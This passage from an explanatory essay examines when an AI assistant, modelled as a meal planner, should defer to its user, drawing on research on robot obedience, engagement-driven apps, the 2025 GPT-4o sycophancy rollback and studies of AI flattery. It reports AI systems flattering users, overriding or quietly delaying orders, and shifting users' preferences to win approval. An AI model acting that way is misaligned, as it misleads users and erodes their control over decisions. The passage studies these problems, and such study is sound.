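A binding instruction that the user can cancel after a delay would stay within that limit. If cancelling takes 24 hours, most cravings will pass before the cancellation takes effect, but a real change of mind will last. A user who has changed her mind would have to eat one more dinner of lentils. The delay should end at once if her doctor has told her to eat meat, and it shouldn't get longer, because a year's delay would amount to the nobleman's document. The delay can still fail, since some cravings come back every evening. But the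 same rule would apply to the barrister and the nurse, because neither has to persuade the planner of anything.

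## How much weight a user's instruction should get

Suppose a meal planner and its user must choose between two plans for the week, one of which serves her goals better. In this invented example, the user alone picks the better plan with probability 0.8, the planner alone picks it with probability 0.85, and their mistakes are independent.

Over 100 weeks, the user and the planner will disagree in about 29. The user is right in 12 of those weeks (0.8 × 0.15) and the planner in 17 (0.2 × 0.85), so she is right in about 41% of their disagreements. If the better plan is worth 10 units more than the other, overriding her choice yields an average gain of about 1.7 units per disagreement.

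That leaves out the harm of being overruled. If the user loses more than 1.7 units each time, because she is annoyed or stops trusting the planner, the planner serves her better by deferring, even though she is usually wrong when they disagree.

The designer can also only estimate how accurate the planner is. If its true accuracy is 0.7, the user is right in about 63% of disagreements, and overriding her loses about 2.6 units each time. A designer who thinks the accuracy is either 0.85 or 0.7 would have to be more than two-thirds sure of the higher figure to expect any gain from overriding, even if users didn't mind being overridden.

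The planner and the user might also tend to make the same mistakes, for example because both believe a misleading label. They would then disagree less often, but overriding would still produce five more good plans in 100 weeks (85 minus 80).

This calculation measures accuracy, so it bears on the best-judge claim but can't settle who has the right to decide.

### A formal model of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats the question mathematically, using "robot" to mean any autonomous system. In one example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

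In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows what she values. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot doesn't know the weights. At every step the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey. She sometimes orders the wrong action. The probability that she orders a particular action is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic her orders are. (This β is unrelated to the one in the training formula.) When β is close to zero she nearly always orders the best action, and when it is very large her orders are almost random.

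Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of a person can do at least as well as one that always obeys her. The robot estimates her preferences from her orders, then takes the action that best fits that estimate. Unless she is perfectly rational, it does better than the obedient robot, and it can do so only by sometimes disobeying her.

A robot can learn from a person's orders to choose better than she does, because random mistakes average out. Suppose the user of the meal planner repeatedly chooses between the same two plans and picks the better one 80% of the time. The plan she picks most often will be the better one about 90% of the time after three choices, and about 99% of the time after eleven.

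The simulations had ten possible actions and ten features. As the robot learned, its advantage over an obedient robot grew and it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best. More erratic people eventually benefited more from the robot, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

When the robot's model left out features that the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, because the robot had more ways to make sense of an order that looked like a mistake, but the robot still eventually gained the full advantage over one that always obeyed.

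Suppose a meal planner's model includes only flavour, price and cooking time, and the user orders a week of expensive, slow-cooked stews. The planner may treat this as an error, but she chose stews because her father is staying with her and has trouble chewing. If the model had also included how soft the food is, the planner would have had a reason to obey.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing a feature the user cares about. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one taken alone. For example, a user might choose among three soups: one low in both salt and fat, one medium in both and one high in both. If the robot's model contains only salt and fat, no weights make the medium soup the single best choice, so a user who orders it must care about something else, such as ginger. If too many orders don't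 fit the model, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this version did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

Whether a robot follows a person's first order also depends on how it estimates the weights. If it looks only for the weights that best explain the orders so far, it will follow the first order whenever any weights could justify it. If it starts from a prior, it might overrule that order.

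Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" for now. Their argument for obedience depends on the robot's limited knowledge, so it would weaken as the robot's model improved. Someone who believes users have a right to decide would want a reason for obedience that still applied after the model improved.

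Researchers are still working on when robots should refuse, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for it. Researchers have also questioned the 2017 model's assumptions that the user's mistakes are random and that her preferences stay the same whatever the planner does, and this later work is more useful for a meal planner.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

If a user plans dinner while hungry and picks the worse plan 80% of the time, her mistakes won't average out. Over eleven choices, there is a 99% chance that most will be wrong, and the assistant will infer with high confidence that she prefers the worse plan.

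*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines this problem on online platforms. It compares a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how much the guest ate. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

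In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The forward-looking self decides whether to open the app. After each item, such as a video, there is some probability that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay.

Suppose a recipe app shows videos. Each is worth 2 units to the user until she has had enough, and nothing after that. Each also takes time she could have spent on something worth 1 unit. On average, she has had enough after five videos. If her impulsive self is in control half the time, she watches one more than she wants, so her session lasts six videos and gives her a net benefit of 4 units.

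The designer could lengthen the average session to nine videos in two ways. More gripping videos could raise to 0.8 the probability that the user's impulsive self takes over. She would then watch four more videos than she wanted, and her benefit would fall to 1 unit. More useful videos could instead hold her real interest for eight videos rather than five, which would raise her benefit to 7 units. The designer would see the same average session length in both cases.

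If the probability rose above about 0.83, the user's forward-looking self would expect to lose from opening the app, and she would stop using it. The designer's figures would have improved steadily until she left. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

These problems arise even when the company only wants its users to be happy. The remedy is better evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues think even a small amount of data from outside the app's usual measurements could help. A meal planner could ask some users on Sunday whether they were glad they had eaten what they ordered on Thursday.

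Kleinberg and colleagues choose to model the forward-looking self's preferences as the user's real ones. Sugden, who doubts that people have an inner rational agent, would presumably reject that choice. It is easier to accept when a user keeps opening an app and regretting it than when she just enjoys chips more than her plans allow.

### When approval governs the assistant

A user's approval may also mislead a designer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this pattern sycophancy, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

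OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of users' positive response. It completed the release on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

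OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. This case differs from an assistant deferring to one person, because OpenAI combined many users' ratings and changed the default for everyone, so someone who wanted blunt criticism got flattery because other people had approved of it.

Later experiments confirm that people tend to prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain spend a few minutes discussing a topic, such as taxes on the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side. The more a participant already supported the assistant's side, the more they trusted it. The correlation was 0.29 when the assistant argued in favour and 0.24 when it argued against. Both effects are modest,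 and the larger accounts for only about 8% of the variation in trust.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether people would prefer a more accurate assistant. They gave GPT-5.4-mini several sets of instructions, one of which told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept arguing for another answer, this version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for a version told to put agreement first.

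In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of an AI assistant, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The responses people enjoy most may therefore differ from the ones they would want on reflection.

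The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model either, although with about 50 people per version in each study, the researchers could have missed a small difference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which people found an assistant less useful and enjoyable when it was made more sycophantic. Designers who seek users' approval may therefore settle on roughly the amount of flattery that models already provide.

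### Whether agreement leads to worse decisions

High ratings matter more because sycophancy does harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

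In one of three experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. The researchers had already reported in a 2025 preprint that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality.

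Sycophancy can also leave factual mistakes uncorrected. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs as they worked on problems than a more sycophantic one did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Where a decision had a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

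Of 249 researchers asked to predict this result, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot gave people enough useful information to outweigh its flattery. When they made it even more sycophantic, most of this benefit disappeared, and people's choices were about as far apart as without a chat.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with one that didn't automatically take the user's side, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. A sycophantic assistant could easily be better than no assistant and worse than a more honest one. People are also likely to care more about a quarrel with their sister than about an investment task set by a researcher, which would make flattery about the quarrel more tempting to believe.

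### Preferences that the assistant helped to create

An assistant may also change what its user wants and then follow the new preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the kind of model that Milli and colleagues used so that the person's preferences can change, partly because of what the assistant does.

In one thought experiment, a woman called Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its designer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating unhealthy food without guilt and is truly content. If she now orders fast food and the assistant complies, it is deferring to a preference that it helped to produce. Her approval can't show that complying was right, because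 the assistant would have gained it whether or not the change in her preferences was good for her.

A version with invented numbers shows why the choice of standard matters. Suppose a user rates a week of her usual dinners at 5 and a week of dinners with sweet sauces at −2. If the planner serves sweet sauces anyway, she gets used to them after three weeks and rates each later week at 8. The table shows the totals over 20 weeks.

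| Whose ratings count | Usual dinners | Sweet dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each week | 100 | 130 |
| Hers at the start | 100 | −40 |
| Hers at the end | 100 | 160 |

A planner that maximises a user's satisfaction week by week will change her tastes, and so will one that optimises for her opinion at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first planner. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble the second.

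Using her original ratings would protect her from the sauces, but it could also hold her to tastes she has good reason to outgrow. If the planner had served vegetables instead, and she had disliked them for three weeks and then loved them, the numbers would be the same as with the sauces, but many people would be glad the planner had persisted. Someone therefore has to judge which influence is legitimate.

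Carroll and colleagues examine five other standards and find a flaw in each. An assistant could follow the preferences the user would have had without it, but then it couldn't help her improve on them. It could avoid influencing her preferences at all, but that might leave it little to do. It could look only one step ahead, which prevents long campaigns of persuasion but still rewards clickbait. It could treat one set of preferences as correct, but somebody would have to decide which set. Finally, it could act only in ways that every possible version of the user would find at least as good as having no assistant. In some of their examples, only doing nothing passes this test.

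They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wants change without a theory of how to do it. That is reasonable, though a friend can usually ask whether the help is welcome and get an informed answer, while users may not know that an assistant has influenced them. Eder and colleagues found that participants thought the assistant was more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.

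An assistant could also change how much its user wants to rely on it. The sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments left people more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested this over several weeks by randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, and its title states the main conclusion. A designer who saw such users return more often might conclude that they had always preferred the assistant's company.

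The designer of a meal planner could measure its influence by withholding its suggestions from a randomly chosen 5% of users. If the other users gradually come to prefer sweeter food and this group doesn't, the planner is probably the cause. The comparison wouldn't show whether users welcomed the change. A user who now likes sweet sauces can still order them, but the designer shouldn't count her satisfaction as evidence that the planner chose well.

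### Responses short of overriding

When the planner and its user disagree, the planner could explain its reasons and let her choose again. Suppose that in the case at the start of this section, she then corrects 60% of her mistakes, but the planner also talks her out of 10% of her good choices. The table shows how many good plans she gets in 100 weeks.

| What the planner does when they disagree | Planner is right 85% of the time | Planner is right 70% of the time |
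|---|---|---|
| Follows her choice in silence | 80 | 80 |
| Overrides her | 85 | 70 |
| Gives its reasons and lets her choose | 89 | 86 |

Explaining does better than overriding even when the planner is more accurate than the user, because it combines what each of them knows. It also does much less damage if the designer has overestimated the planner. The result depends on the user being able to tell good reasons from bad ones. If she gave in 60% of the time regardless of who was right, the total would be 83 with the more accurate planner and 74 with the less accurate one, and in the second case she would do better without an explanation.

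Explanations also take up her time. With the more accurate planner, she would have to listen to 29 of them to get nine better plans, so each explanation is worth about 3 units. If listening to one bothers her more than that, the planner should save explanations for choices where more is at stake.

There are several other responses that stop short of overriding, and they suit different situations.

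| Response | When it fits | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The user may lack an important fact | She has already heard it |
| Ask | The instruction is unclear, or the assistant may lack a fact | The answer wouldn't change what the assistant does |
| Delay | The wish may pass, and the result is hard to undo | Waiting is itself costly |
| Offer a reversible step | A short trial would teach the user something | One mistake could do serious harm |
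| Comply while stating disagreement | The user understands the risk and mainly affects herself | The choice would seriously harm someone else |

The planner could reasonably give more than one of these responses to the user with high blood pressure who asks for a week of salty noodle soups. It might first ask whether the soups are for her, since she may be cooking for a flatmate. Milli and colleagues' results support asking, because an order that looks wrong is often a sign that the assistant's model has left something out. Dey and colleagues found that current models tend to ask too little when a preference is uncertain.

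If the soups are for her, a warning should tell her something she can use, such as how much salt each one contains and which similar soups contain less. Repeating it every evening would add no information, and she would soon stop reading it.

Delaying a user's instruction can amount to overriding it. A planner that makes a user wait until tomorrow for the soup she wants tonight has refused her request. A delay is easier to justify when she asked for it in advance, or when the planner is about to do something it can't reverse, such as paying for a year of soup deliveries. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a forced break can help when the user's impulsive self is in control, because it gives her forward-looking self a chance to decide. The same break would only annoy someone who was enjoying herself and wanted to go on.

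A reversible step might be to order soups for two days and then review the plan. By then the user may be tired of them, or may have found that she likes the low-salt version. The planner has to tell her that it has ordered only two days' worth, because otherwise it has overridden most of her instruction without her knowledge.

If she has heard about the salt and still wants the full week of soups, the planner can order them and say once that it would have chosen differently. That way it respects her right to decide without pretending to agree. Its opinion also stays useful, since users learn little from an assistant that approves of everything. But Naveed and Fain's results suggest that she may like the planner less for disagreeing, so a designer who trains on immediate ratings will tend to train it to stop. Asking her a week later whether the comment was useful would be a fairer test.

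Users could also decide in advance how much disagreement they want. *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* (Joshi, 2024) argues that users will have to make this choice themselves, because companies have little reason to sell an assistant that challenges its users and governments can't easily police private conversations. An instruction such as "tell me when you think I'm making a mistake", given when the user is calm, is probably better evidence of what they want than a thumbs-down given just after the assistant corrects them. Most people will never write such an instruction, however, so the designer still has to choose how often the assistant disagrees by default.
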